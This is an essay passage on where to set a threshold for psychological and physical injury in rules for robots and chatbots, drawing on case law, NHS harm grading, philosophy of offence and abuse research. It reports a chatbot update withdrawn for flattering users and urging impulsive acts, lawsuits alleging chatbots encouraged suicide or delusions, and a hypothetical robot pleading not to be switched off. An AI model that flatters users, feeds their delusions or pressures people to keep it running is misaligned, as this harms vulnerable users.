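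Hafeez-Baig and English, in *Re-thinking the Requirement for a "Recognisable Psychiatric Illness"*, object that this leaves too much to the individual judge, because the court didn't say how serious or prolonged the disturbance must be. They concede that the diagnostic test misses a "middle class" of people who suffer more than ordinary distress but have no recognised illness. They doubt that anyone can devise a criterion to pick out the deserving cases in that group, since mental disturbance varies by degree with no natural break. They propose keeping the requirement of an illness but letting a credible expert identify one that the diagnostic manuals don't yet list.

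The proposal would help people with conditions that psychiatrists are only beginning to describe. It would have done little for the woman in *R v D*, who had familiar symptoms but, according to two of the three experts, no diagnosable condition.

The Canadian test fits the psychological evidence better. If distress varies by degree, a test based on degree measures the right thing. According to advisers to the Law Commission, the diagnostic manuals don't always identify the people whose functioning is most impaired. Under the English test, defendants can find out their legal position more easily, which matters a great deal when the penalty is prison. The case for requiring a diagnosis is weaker for robots, because their designers would mostly respond to a breach by changing the design, so this certainty matters less.

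Australia and New Zealand generally follow the English rule in negligence claims, as Hafeez-Baig and English explain, but nearly all American states allow some claims for negligently caused distress, including fright.

### Products that damage mental health

The European Union uses something close to the diagnostic test in its new rules on defective products. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from such products even if they weren't at fault. Personal injury now expressly includes damage to psychological health, if the damage is "medically recognised and medically certified", affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment.

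Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It applies to products, including software, that reach the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), so it could cover a companion chatbot as well as a physical robot. A manufacturer can't avoid liability on the grounds that the machine learned its dangerous behaviour after sale, or make a defective product safe by adding a warning label.

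Besides proving a psychiatric illness, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the illness. Someone who becomes depressed after a robot correctly tells him that his pension is worthless probably couldn't prove both.

Under the directive, a company may have to pay for recovering a customer's deleted photographs, but not for a month of distress that no doctor has certified. Each country's law governs compensation for pain and suffering, which must result from a kind of damage that the directive covers.

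### A bad hour, a bad month and a lasting disorder

Hospitals in England use a graded scale instead of a single line. When something goes wrong with a patient's care, staff record the physical and psychological harm separately. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines three grades of psychological harm:

- Low harm includes distress that needs no more than a single visit to a doctor or clinic, or that disrupts normal activities for no more than a few days.
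- Moderate harm includes distress that disrupts normal activities for more than a few days, needs a course of treatment shorter than six months, or leads to a new diagnosis with recovery expected within six months.
- Severe harm includes distress that disrupts normal activities or needs treatment for more than six months, or a new diagnosis without recovery expected in that time.

A significant worsening of an existing mental illness counts the same as a new diagnosis. Meeting one criterion is enough for a grade, so harm can be graded moderate or even severe when the patient hasn't seen a psychiatrist. The staff who record the harm don't need to be mental health specialists.

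Suppose a hospital's information robot reads from the wrong file and tells a woman that she has cancer. In the first version, a nurse corrects the mistake within an hour, and the woman is shaken but fine by evening. In the second, she sleeps badly for a month, can't concentrate and stays off work, then recovers without seeing a doctor. In the third, a psychiatrist diagnoses an anxiety disorder, and she is still in treatment a year later. The table shows whether each test would count her condition as serious enough, leaving aside whether anyone would be liable.

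| Test | Bad hour | Bad month | Lasting disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English criminal law | No | Only with a diagnosis | Yes |
| Canadian negligence law | No | Possibly | Yes |
| EU product liability | No | Only if medically certified | Yes |
| NHS England | Low harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |

The tests differ only over the bad month. Psychiatrists can diagnose depression after two weeks of symptoms, so a doctor might well have found an illness if she had gone to see one. Under the English and European tests, her claim could fail just because she never saw a doctor. A robot's designers should still count the month as an injury, because she lost a month of work and sleep even without a diagnosis.

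For most of the bad hour, the woman may have believed she was dying, yet her distress gets the same grade as a patient's irritation at a cancelled appointment, if staff record the irritation at all. The scale measures how long distress lasts and what it disrupts, but not how intense it is. The English test doesn't account for intensity either, since even extreme panic falls outside it. A sensible rule for a robot would set the threshold for injury at moderate harm but still give low harms some weight, with more for terror than for irritation.

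Duration is also hard to use in practice, because nobody can observe it at the time. NHS England tells staff to grade the harm that occurred and revise the grade as they learn more, but a robot has to decide before it speaks, so it would need to predict how the woman will be sleeping in three weeks. Designers could more realistically restrict the kinds of act that tend to cause lasting distress, for example by forbidding the robot to announce any test result that staff haven't checked.

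The scale needs work because its psychological grades can overlap. Physical harm must meet every item on a list to count as low, but psychological harm need meet only one. On a literal reading, a woman who develops a new mental illness but sees her doctor only once has suffered both low and moderate harm. Staff would presumably choose the higher grade. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2024/25 (January to March 2025)* reports "low confidence" in the psychological grades while staff get used to them. According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication*, the agency still called the data field experimental a year later.

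In the same data, 94.2% of the 739,846 incidents with a recorded degree of harm in early 2026 involved low or no physical harm. If psychological harm follows a roughly similar pattern, a rule that forbids low harm will be broken far more often than one that forbids only moderate or more severe harm.

Raising the threshold doesn't fully resolve Herbie's dilemma. Suppose the file was the right one and the woman does have cancer. The news may well cause her months of distress, but hiding it could deprive her of the chance of treatment. Courts avoid this difficulty because a claimant or prosecutor must prove more than injury. A doctor who breaks true news with care has neither assaulted the patient nor been negligent, however badly she takes it. A rule against injury needs a similar additional requirement, which would let a robot answer a sincere question truthfully. The rule could still govern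 how the robot answers, since a patient who learns of her cancer from a machine in a corridor has a fair complaint about how she was told.

### A line that has moved before

Critics of a threshold for psychological injury may worry that it will shift over time, and the law's history gives them some grounds. As Hafeez-Baig and English describe, common-law courts at first refused to compensate any mental injury without a physical one. Judges later allowed claims from people who had reasonably feared injury to themselves or their families. When they dropped that condition, they introduced others, such as closeness to the victim and to the accident. The phrase "recognisable psychiatric illness" dates from an English judgment of 1970, and Canada stopped requiring such an illness in 2017.

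Each step allowed more people to count as injured. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether courts were discovering injuries or stretching the meaning of the word, and whether a robot that followed the courts would eventually have to treat every disappointment as an injury, as Herbie did.

The reply is that the earlier lines excluded people who were really injured. The symptoms of the victims of Ireland's silent calls included palpitations, breathing difficulties, sleeplessness and a nervous skin condition. These would have been just as real under a law that counted only cuts and broken bones. More than a century ago, a Canadian chief justice admitted he couldn't find the line between damage to the body and damage to the nervous system, and observed that either could incapacitate the victim. In *Saadati*, Justice Brown blamed the old restrictions on "dubious perceptions" of psychiatry and mental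 illness.

The record mostly supports the reply. English and Canadian courts came to accept more causes of mental injury, and Canadian courts also accepted more kinds of evidence for it, but both still excluded ordinary upset. English criminal law has also raised its threshold for mental harm. In a 1954 case, a judge was willing to let a jury treat a wife's "hysterical and nervous condition" after an assault as actual bodily harm, on evidence that her distress had lasted more than a day. *Chan Fook* rejected that approach in 1993.

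The worry applies more strongly to the Canadian test, because a judge's idea of "ordinary" anxieties can change without announcement. A fixed period such as six months is harder to reinterpret. Diagnostic criteria also change, but psychiatrists publish the revisions.

Lord Steyn accepted that Parliament wasn't thinking of psychiatric illness when it passed the 1861 Act, but he thought judges should read the Act in the light of the best current science. Robot designers could adopt the same policy by reviewing the threshold at set intervals and recording why they changed it. They could then tell whether they had moved it because researchers had learned something about distress or because people had started to use the word "injury" more freely.

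## Verbal abuse and harmful conversations with machines

A robot's words, unlike a blow from its arm, hurt people mainly through what they believe. If a hospital delivery robot tells a patient that she is a burden to the ward, the remark might spoil her week. It has no effect on her if it is in a language she doesn't understand, and she might laugh if she knows that somebody has tampered with the software.

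The effect of an insult depends so much on the hearer that designers can't measure it the way engineers measure a blow. For the same reason, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that upsetting people with insults violates any of their rights.

### Distress that depends on a belief

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, uses "distress" for any feeling that a person dislikes having at the time. Some distress comes directly from a stimulus, such as pain, nausea or the screech of chalk on a blackboard. Other distress, such as fear, humiliation or grief, depends on a belief and would stop if the person dropped that belief. Thomson argues that people have a claim, meaning a right that constrains how others behave, against anyone who would cause them direct distress, but not against anyone who would cause them distress that depends on a belief.

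She starts with people who react irrationally. One hears a sneeze and is terrified because he thinks the sneezer is trying to give him cancer. Another feels profound grief when he learns that there are three bits of lint on his carpet. Neither the sneezer nor the person who mentioned the lint has violated a claim. A dentist's drill is different because the patient cannot control whether it hurts or how much.

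Thomson rejects the reply that irrational people forfeit a claim that everyone else keeps. In her example, a judge pinches the nose of a young lawyer, Alfred, who reasonably feels insulted. The pinch violates Alfred's claim over his own body. If the insult violated a second claim, then anyone forced to pinch either Alfred or a colleague who had steeled himself against such insults ought to choose the colleague, even if that pinch were slightly worse. Thomson thinks this conclusion can't be right.

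The case doesn't establish Thomson's conclusion. People may hesitate to choose the colleague because it would be unfair to penalize him for his self-control, but this doesn't show that Alfred's humiliation is morally irrelevant. Thomson's test for pain also seems to undermine her view. She argues that people must have a claim against pain because it would be wrong to hurt one person to spare five others a comparable pain. It seems just as wrong to humiliate one patient to spare five others a comparable humiliation. Thomson raises a similar case about embarrassment but never directly answers it.

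Unusually fragile bodies create the same problem as irrational fears. Feinberg wrote, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that someone who "can be blown over by a sneeze" can't demand that the government stop other people's normally harmless activities. A man with almost no immune system can't order everyone else out of the building either. We limit what these people can demand while still accepting that falls and illness matter, and we could treat humiliation the same way.

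Thomson allows some exceptions. A promise or a law can create a claim against belief-based distress. Shouting a threat at a man on a ladder also wrongs him if the fright would make him fall. She doesn't count distress itself as harm, but she accepts that it can cause harm, which for her includes lasting damage to the mind. A parent whose abuse leaves a child unable to deal normally with other people has harmed that child.

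A robot that followed Thomson's principles could upset people with words but not disable them. English courts use a similar threshold for psychiatric injury, but they look for a diagnosis rather than the lost abilities that Thomson looks for.

Her distinction also keeps other people's disapproval from limiting what a robot may do for its users. She was responding partly to the legal scholar Robert Bork, who in 1971 compared a law that spared the majority anguish by banning contraceptives with a law against smoke pollution. If moral outrage counted in the same way as nausea, a pharmacy robot might have to stop dispensing contraceptives whenever enough people were upset to know that it did.

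### Offence as a nuisance

Feinberg didn't count offence as harm, but he thought the law could sometimes forbid it, because it resembles a nuisance such as a foul smell. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) recounts his stories about a bus passenger who is on her way to an important appointment when people near her eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. They do her no harm in Feinberg's sense, but she can't think about anything else until she gets off.

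Feinberg would ban only some offensive conduct, and *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) summarises his test. Legislators consider how many people the conduct offends, how strongly, and how easily they could avoid it. They weigh this against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether he could do it elsewhere, and its value to society. A robot that swears at a bedridden patient clearly fails this test, because she can't leave and the swearing serves no purpose. A robot that tells a visitor that visiting hours are over passes, even if he is offended.

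One weakness of the test is that it takes people's reactions as given. Simester and von Hirsch point out that the test could justify a ban on begging if enough people found beggars irritating enough. They argue that offensive conduct must also be wrong, and that whoever objects to it must have a reason beyond disliking it. Unlike a man who can't stand a stranger's luminous orange tie, someone who is insulted has such a reason, because people have a claim, based on human dignity, against intentionally demeaning treatment. The words must be insulting, not just feel insulting to the hearer, for example because the speaker intends them as grossly derogatory and others understand them that way.

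This approach suits robots fairly well, because designers can check a robot's words in advance but not the feelings of everyone who will hear them. Intention is harder to apply, since a robot that repeats a slur from its training data may not mean anything by it. Designers would have to go by how an ordinary listener would understand the word.

Simpson raises a different objection to Feinberg, that regulating offence may produce more of it. He distinguishes an immediate feeling of aversion from the lasting grievance that may follow, which depends on what the event means to the person. A woman who glimpses a man's genitals because his clothes slipped on a sports field gets roughly the same initial shock as a woman targeted by a flasher, but the second woman is much more likely to stay upset. Simpson argues that laws against offence encourage people to see their grievances as important and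 to dwell on them. He doubts that noise laws have this effect, because people's dislike of loud noise depends much less on their culture.

Simpson concedes that his argument depends partly on empirical facts, and he offers no data. The argument is also weaker for robots than for laws, because a law publicly states what people may reasonably resent, whereas hardly anyone will notice a software filter that stops a robot from swearing. But a robot that apologised at length and filed a report whenever somebody frowned could have the effect he fears.

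Some distress may even be worth having. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill must have seen moral distress as good because it shakes people out of complacency. A robot that avoided every upsetting subject would be a poor conversation partner for anyone who wanted to think.

### One insult and a year of them

In 1942 the US Supreme Court said that some words "by their very utterance inflict injury". Wright, in *Harm and Offense Today*, sees the link between offence and harm as much looser. He imagines someone insulting the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, who fully understands the insult but is not harmed by it.

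American courts seldom treat a single insult as grounds for a claim. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, supports a claim for severe emotional distress if someone caused it deliberately or recklessly through "extreme and outrageous" conduct. It excludes mere insults and petty indignities, on the view that people must tolerate some rough language.

Repetition makes a large difference. In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), Teresa Harris sued the equipment rental company where she had been a manager. Its president had often insulted her for being a woman and made sexual remarks to her. A lower court rejected her claim because his behaviour had not seriously affected her psychological well-being. The Supreme Court unanimously dropped that requirement, so employees can sue before they have a breakdown. They must show that they found the workplace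 hostile or abusive and that a reasonable person would too. Judges consider how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating or merely offensive, and whether it interfered with the employee's work.

The Harris test applies only to discrimination on grounds such as sex or race, so a boss who is equally vile to everyone may not violate it. It would still be a good model for a rule about robots, since a hospital can count a robot's rude remarks to a patient and stop them before she becomes ill.

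The case for treating a pattern of abuse more seriously than a single insult depends on evidence that the pattern does lasting damage. In *Comparative relationships between physical and verbal abuse of children*, Bellis, Hughes and colleagues (2025) combined seven surveys from England and Wales, conducted between 2012 and 2024, with usable answers from 20,687 adults. The surveys asked whether people had suffered physical or verbal abuse before the age of 18, and how they had felt over the past two weeks. The researchers classed well-being as low if a person's score was more than one standard deviation below that survey's average.

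| Abuse in childhood | Odds ratio for low well-being (95% interval) | Adults with low well-being | Adults who rarely or never felt close to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 16.0% | 7.7% |
| Physical only | 1.52 (1.30–1.77) | 22.4% | 9.9% |
| Verbal only | 1.64 (1.44–1.87) | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| Both | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 29.1% | 18.2% |

The figures are adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, local deprivation, sexual abuse and domestic violence, among other things. An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. Among adults who reported neither kind of abuse, the odds of low well-being were $0.16/0.84 \approx 0.19$. Multiplying by 1.64 gives about 0.31, and converting back gives

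$$\frac{0.31}{1 + 0.31} \approx 24\%.$$

Verbal abuse was associated with about eight extra cases of low well-being per hundred adults. The study suggests that verbal and physical abuse are similarly associated with unhappiness in later life, though their intervals overlap too heavily to show that verbal abuse is worse. The similarity is striking because the law treats a slap as an assault but usually doesn't treat an insult as an offence.

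The data have serious limits. People had to recall their childhoods, sometimes more than half a century later, and some may have forgotten abuse or chosen not to mention it. Unhappy adults may also remember their parents more harshly. In the household surveys, between 49% and 70% of the people approached took part. Because the surveys recorded one moment in adult life, they can't prove that the abuse caused the unhappiness.

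The most important gap for setting a threshold is that Bellis and colleagues had no measure of the abuse's severity, frequency or duration. They can't say whether ten insults do damage or it takes a thousand. They cite a Finnish study in which adults who had suffered severe verbal abuse as children were more than three times as likely to have clinical depression and anxiety as those who had suffered milder abuse or none, which suggests that the amount matters. An insult from a parent, on whom a child depends for everything, may also do far more damage than the same words from a delivery robot.

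Bellis and colleagues found that reports of physical abuse fell from about 20% among people born between 1950 and 1979 to 10% among those born since 2000. Reports of verbal abuse rose from about 12% among people born before 1950 to nearly 20% among the youngest. The researchers suggest that some parents may have replaced smacking with shouting, though they say this needs more research. If they are right, a rule that only prohibits robots from causing physical injury may similarly shift harm to forms that nobody is measuring.

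Critics of bigoted speech can also argue from its long-term effects on health, without relying on offence. *Bigoted Insults, Harm, and the Intentional Infliction of Pain* (Miller, 2025) summarises Melina Constantine Bell's view that bigoted insults are harmful because they contribute to health problems and similar conditions. However, a bigot's blood pressure may also rise when he meets the people he despises, and a test based only on health would have to count that as well. A test could exclude his stress by also requiring, as Simester and von Hirsch do, that the conduct be wrong.

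### Conversations that do harm without hurting

A chatbot can harm someone without saying anything unkind. If a man in the early stages of mania tells it that he has discovered a new law of physics, and it agrees, he will probably enjoy the conversation. Simpson quotes the philosopher Douglas Husak's observation that people can be unaware of being harmed but not of being offended. A chatbot whose only test for harm was distress would keep agreeing with the man.

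In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot ChatGPT because it was too agreeable. The company said the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Several families have sued chatbot companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 both companies agreed to settle her case and several others. A settlement means that no court will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

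The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The company denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused the product. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some from people who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. These figures measure how often a chatbot talks to someone at risk, but not how often it makes them worse. Any group of 800 million people would include many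 who were suicidal before they used ChatGPT.

Dependence is harder to classify than delusion. A widower who talks to a robot every evening and misses it when it breaks has become attached to it, but people get attached to radios and dogs too. On Thomson's account of harm, it would matter whether he had lost any abilities because of the attachment, for example if he could no longer bring himself to talk to his neighbours. Such a loss could be hard to notice, because it may happen slowly and he may not complain.

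### How rule-makers word the line

The European Union's AI Act sets a high threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", either through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, this harm can be psychological, physical or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, its duration, whether it is reversible, how it accumulates and how vulnerable the person is.

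Those factors allow for small effects that build up slowly, which a test applied to one remark at a time would miss. But besides significant harm, somebody must show that the system used a forbidden technique or exploited one of the listed weaknesses, and that this distorted the person's behaviour. A chatbot that agrees with everything may not meet those conditions, and loneliness and grief are not on the list of weaknesses.

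California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026, and its requirements mostly don't depend on how much harm a chatbot causes. Companies must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People can sue if a violation injures them, but the duties apply before anyone is hurt. Companies can follow such rules more easily than a ban on significant harm, but a chatbot that gives every reminder on time could still encourage a user's delusion.

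China is considering a much lower threshold. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that one of the industry ministry's nine planned standards for humanoid robots would cover ethics. It would forbid robots to induce emotional dependence in users and would limit "excessive" emotional companionship. Robots would have to keep reminding people that they are dealing with a robot, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. The ministry is still consulting on the plan to write the standard, so the detailed wording may not be ready for some time.

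Manufacturers are already selling the kind of robot the plan is meant to cover. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the Chinese company UBTech unveiled a line of lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship in June 2026 and took more than 13,361 advance orders, with prices starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). The robots run a language model designed to recognise more than 20 emotions. UBTech insists that they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". Within days of the launch, two industry bodies issued an initiative to guide the development of such robots.

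The Chinese plan would cover the widower's case, which the European ban probably would not, because it covers dependence itself and doesn't require significant harm to follow. Its reach therefore depends heavily on how "induce" and "excessive" are interpreted. People also look forward to a good carer's visits, and banning every robot that people are fond of would deprive some of them of company they want. A narrower rule could target specific tactics, such as a robot pleading with its owner not to switch it off or discouraging him from seeing friends. The plan would also require a single control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. This should help users who find the robot's affection tiresome, but those who have come to depend on that affection are the least likely to turn it off.

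## Whose sensitivity sets the threshold

Whoever writes a threshold for injury has to decide whose reaction counts, because people differ in how they take bumps, noise and bad news. A robot's chatter, for example, can comfort one patient and wear out another in the next bed.

### Four designs and one shove

There are four main ways to decide:

- The ordinary-person design sets one limit for everybody, at the most that a person of normal strength and nerves can take.
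- The most-sensitive design also sets one limit for everybody, but at the most that the frailest person can take.
- The individual design gives each person a separate limit.
- The known-weakness design starts from the ordinary limit and lowers it for someone only if the robot knows, or should know, that the person is frailer than usual.

Suppose the delivery robot in the hospital corridor has a padded arm for moving people out of its way. It gives three people the same light shove of 50 N, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The first is a sturdy porter. The second is a woman on crutches, who would fall if pushed with more than 40 N. The third is a man who looks healthy but has a bone disease, and a push of more than 20 N would crack his rib. The table shows whether the shove breaks the rule under each design. The figures are invented.

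| Person | Largest safe push | Ordinary person (limit 100 N) | Most sensitive (limit 10 N) | Individual | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 150 N | No | Yes | No | No |
| Woman on crutches | 40 N | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man with hidden bone disease | 20 N | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot follows the rule under the ordinary-person design, yet two people are injured. Under the most-sensitive design, it breaks the rule three times, once by shoving a porter who barely noticed. To comply, it could never push anyone with more than 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, which would make its arm almost useless. A limit this strict makes sense only where following it sacrifices little, as with flashing images on web pages.

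The individual design matches the injuries exactly, so it is attractive for judging the robot afterwards. It is less useful beforehand, because the robot may learn how fragile the man's bones are only when his rib cracks. It would also let the robot shove the porter with 140 N, which he could reasonably resent even if it didn't injure him.

Under the known-weakness design, a push $L$ breaks the rule when

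$$L > \min(S, K),$$

where $S$ is the ordinary limit and $K$ is the limit suggested by whatever the robot knows or should know about the person. The robot can see the crutches, so the woman's limit drops to 40 N. It has no clue about the man's bones, so his limit stays at 100 N. If his hospital wristband mentions the disease, his limit drops to 20 N and the same shove breaks the rule. Because the formula takes the smaller number, knowledge can lower the limit but never raise it, and the porter's strength doesn't earn him harder shoves.

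Courts combine these designs, using different ones at different stages of the same case.

### Bells, crashes and flies

In the 1880s, Jesse Rogers was recovering from severe sunstroke in a house near a Catholic church in Massachusetts. He had convulsions when Thomas Elliott, who managed the church's property, rang the bell. Petersen recounts in *Rogers v. Elliott* that Rogers's doctor told Elliott the bell was to blame. Elliott replied that he would keep ringing it whatever happened to Rogers, and he rang it again the next day.

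Rogers lost in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court. In *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), Justice Knowlton held that noise is a nuisance only if it would seriously affect "people generally". The standard is not set by people who are painfully sensitive to the noise or by those who have grown used to it. If it were, a factory might be lawful with respect to every neighbour but one, and it could become illegal when a guest arrived next door or an invalid slept badly. Knowlton thought such a changeable standard would "paralyze industrial enterprises".

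A New York court used the same test in 1979, according to LexPlug's *Impellizerri v. Jamesville Federated Church*. The church played its bells for about four minutes at a time, three times a day and four times on Sundays. A couple living nearby, whose son had a neurological disease, complained that the bells kept him awake.

Knowlton's argument is strong for bells, because a bell reaches everyone at once and the ringer can't make it quieter for one house. But the robot's arm touches one person at a time. It can push the woman on crutches more gently without changing how it treats the porter, so the argument supports a uniform limit for the robot's alarm better than for its arm.

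Judges also use the ordinary person as the standard in accident cases. In October 1938, a woman who sold fish had just got off a tram in Edinburgh when a speeding motorcyclist, John Young, hit a car about 15 metres away and was fatally injured. She heard the collision but did not see it, and she later saw blood on the road. The shock left her unable to work for some time. She was eight months pregnant, and her child was stillborn the following month, although the trial judge was not satisfied that the shock had caused this.

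In the House of Lords' *Bourhill v Young* (1942), all five judges rejected Bourhill's claim against Young's estate, mainly because Young could not have foreseen injuring someone who stood where she did. Lord Wright also asked whether a person of normal nerves would have fallen ill. He argued that if drivers had to answer for every unusual weakness, they would in effect be insuring everyone they passed. He said that a man who bleeds dangerously at the slightest contact can't complain if somebody brushes against him in a crowd. Lord Porter thought a driver could expect people in the street to have "the customary phlegm".

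Judges disagree about how much composure an ordinary person has. In 1939 the Court of Appeal awarded damages to mourners who suffered shock when a tram hit a hearse and overturned the coffin. Lord Wright later considered the mourners so sensitive that no driver could have foreseen their reaction, but plenty of people would be badly shaken to see a relative's coffin tipped over. He admitted his standard was vague and left it to the good sense of the judge or jury in each case.

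Waddah Mustapha was replacing an empty bottle of drinking water when he saw a dead fly, and part of another, in the unopened new one. He became obsessed with what this meant for his family's health and developed major depression, a phobia and anxiety. The trial judge awarded him $341,775. In *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the supplier had been careless, that his illness was an injury and that the flies had caused it. He still lost, because he had not shown that a person of "ordinary fortitude" would foreseeably have become seriously ill.

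*Dead Fly in Culligan's Bottle of Water* (Basman Rose Law, 2009) includes the medical experts' description of Mustapha's reaction as "highly unusual". Nobody had asked them how an ordinary person would have reacted. The Supreme Court said that the trial judge should not have relied on Mustapha's own history and circumstances, including his unusual concern about cleanliness.

The ordinary-person standard therefore determines whether someone else is liable for an injury, not whether the injury occurred. Asimov's rule has no separate test for liability, so a robot that delivered the bottle would have violated the rule.

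### Paying for a thin skull

Once a court decides that someone has done wrong, the victim's frailty is no longer an excuse. In *Dulieu v White and Sons* (1901), a horse-drawn van burst into a London pub. The pregnant barmaid was not hit, but the fright made her give birth prematurely. The judges allowed her claim because she had reasonably feared for her own safety. One of them, Kennedy, said that a man run over by a careless driver can recover damages even if he was hurt only because he had "an unusually thin skull". Lawyers call this the thin-skull rule.

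An American case shows how small the wrong can be. At a school in Waukesha, Wisconsin, 11-year-old George Putney reached his foot across the aisle and very lightly kicked 14-year-old Andrew Vosburg below the knee. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Vosburg v. Putney*, Vosburg had hurt the same leg about six weeks earlier, which Putney didn't know. The leg became swollen and extremely painful, a surgeon had to remove part of the shin bone, and Vosburg never regained full use of it.

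In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer is liable for all the injuries that result directly from the wrong, even those he could not have foreseen. Putney's kick was wrong because the teacher had already called the class to order. The court would have hesitated to call it unlawful if the boys had been playing outside, since children in a playground accept some rough treatment. Putney could therefore have caused the same severe injury there without being liable. A robot's light shove may likewise be acceptable in a crowded corridor but not at a bedside.

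The judges ordered a new trial because a doctor had given his opinion on what caused the inflammation without taking Vosburg's earlier wound into account. If the bone was already diseased and getting worse, the kick may only have hastened the damage. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Thin skull & crumbling skull* explains that in Canada a wrongdoer pays in full if the victim had a stable weakness, but only for the additional damage if the victim's condition would have deteriorated anyway.

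Under the thin-skull rule, someone who causes a small injury can be liable for much greater harm that results from it. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten zinc splashed a factory worker and burned his lip. The burn triggered a cancer that killed him three years later, and the judge held his employer liable for his death as well as the burn.

### Weaknesses the agent should expect

Edward Paris worked in a council garage in London and was practically blind in his left eye. In May 1947 he was hammering at a bolt when a piece of metal flew into his right eye and left him completely blind. The council had not given him goggles. A witness with 37 years' experience said he had never seen a mechanic wear them for such repairs.

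In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a majority of the House of Lords ruled that the council should have given Paris goggles because it knew he had only one good eye, even if it had no duty to provide them for everyone else. The Court of Appeal had thought that a worker's disability mattered only if it made an accident more likely, whereas Paris's made the consequences of an accident worse. Lord Simonds dissented from the result but agreed that an employer owes a duty to each employee as an individual and must consider how badly an accident would injure him.

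A small calculation shows how goggles could be necessary for one man and not for another. Suppose each working eye has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being lost to flying metal. On an invented scale, losing one of two good eyes is a harm of 20, losing one's only good eye is a harm of 100, and wearing goggles all year is a nuisance of 0.05. The expected harm without goggles is

$$\frac{2 \times 20}{1000} = 0.04 \quad \text{for a colleague with two good eyes,}$$

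$$\frac{1 \times 100}{1000} = 0.10 \quad \text{for Paris.}$$

Goggles are worth the trouble for Paris but not quite for his colleague. If the loss of one eye is given a slightly higher figure, both men should have had goggles, and many people would now choose that higher figure.

The council knew Paris personally, but in *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964) the House of Lords considered a weakness that the workers had no particular reason to know about. Haley, who was blind, was walking with a white cane. Workers digging a trench in the pavement had laid a long-handled tool across it as a barrier, sloping from a few inches above the ground to about two feet. His cane missed the tool, and he fell and was left deaf. Casemine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* reports the judges' reasoning that the workers should have expected a blind person, since blind people often use city pavements,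 and that a light fence like those the Post Office already used would have protected him. The judges distinguished *Bourhill* because blindness is not a rare peculiarity.

Frail visitors and patients are so common in a hospital that a robot should expect them even if it knows nothing about the person in front of it. Under the known-weakness design, the limit for a stranger might therefore fall from 100 N to 40 N. The 50 N shove would then break the rule even against the porter, unless the robot had good reason to think he was robust. But this lower limit would still not protect the man with the bone disease, whose condition is rare and hidden.

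Legislators in New South Wales put a similar combination into their Civil Liability Act 2002. As quoted by the Australian legal scholar Luntz, the Act imposes a duty to avoid causing mental harm only if someone "of normal fortitude" might foreseeably develop a recognised psychiatric illness. But courts may consider what the defendant knew, or ought to have known, about the victim's fortitude. The judges in Mustapha's case allowed for the same exception, but they had no evidence that the water company knew he was unusually sensitive.

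*Rogers* doesn't fit this pattern, since Elliott knew exactly what the bell did to his neighbour. Knowlton mentioned "considerations of humanity" but found no legal duty to stop. One reason to accept his decision is that otherwise anyone could silence a church by telling its staff about an illness. Similarly, any visitor could halt a robot's deliveries if saying he couldn't bear the sight of it were enough. How much giving way would disrupt the work also matters. A robot can easily avoid one patient's room, but not the only corridor to the pharmacy. Skipping a few peals for a man with convulsions seems closer to avoiding the room, and a kinder rule would have required it.

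### Why one case uses several standards

The ordinary-person standard disregards the victim's frailty, while the thin-skull rule makes the wrongdoer pay for it. Lord Wright resolved this apparent conflict by separating blame from compensation. People need to know before they act what they may do, and they can't adjust to weaknesses they have no way of discovering. After an accident, someone must bear the loss, and it is fairer for it to fall on a careless party than on one who merely had weak bones.

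Let $H$ be the harm that the particular victim actually suffers. In a simplified version of the law, where the size of the push is all that makes it wrongful, the hospital owes

$$\text{damages} = \begin{cases} H & \text{if } L > \min(S, K) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

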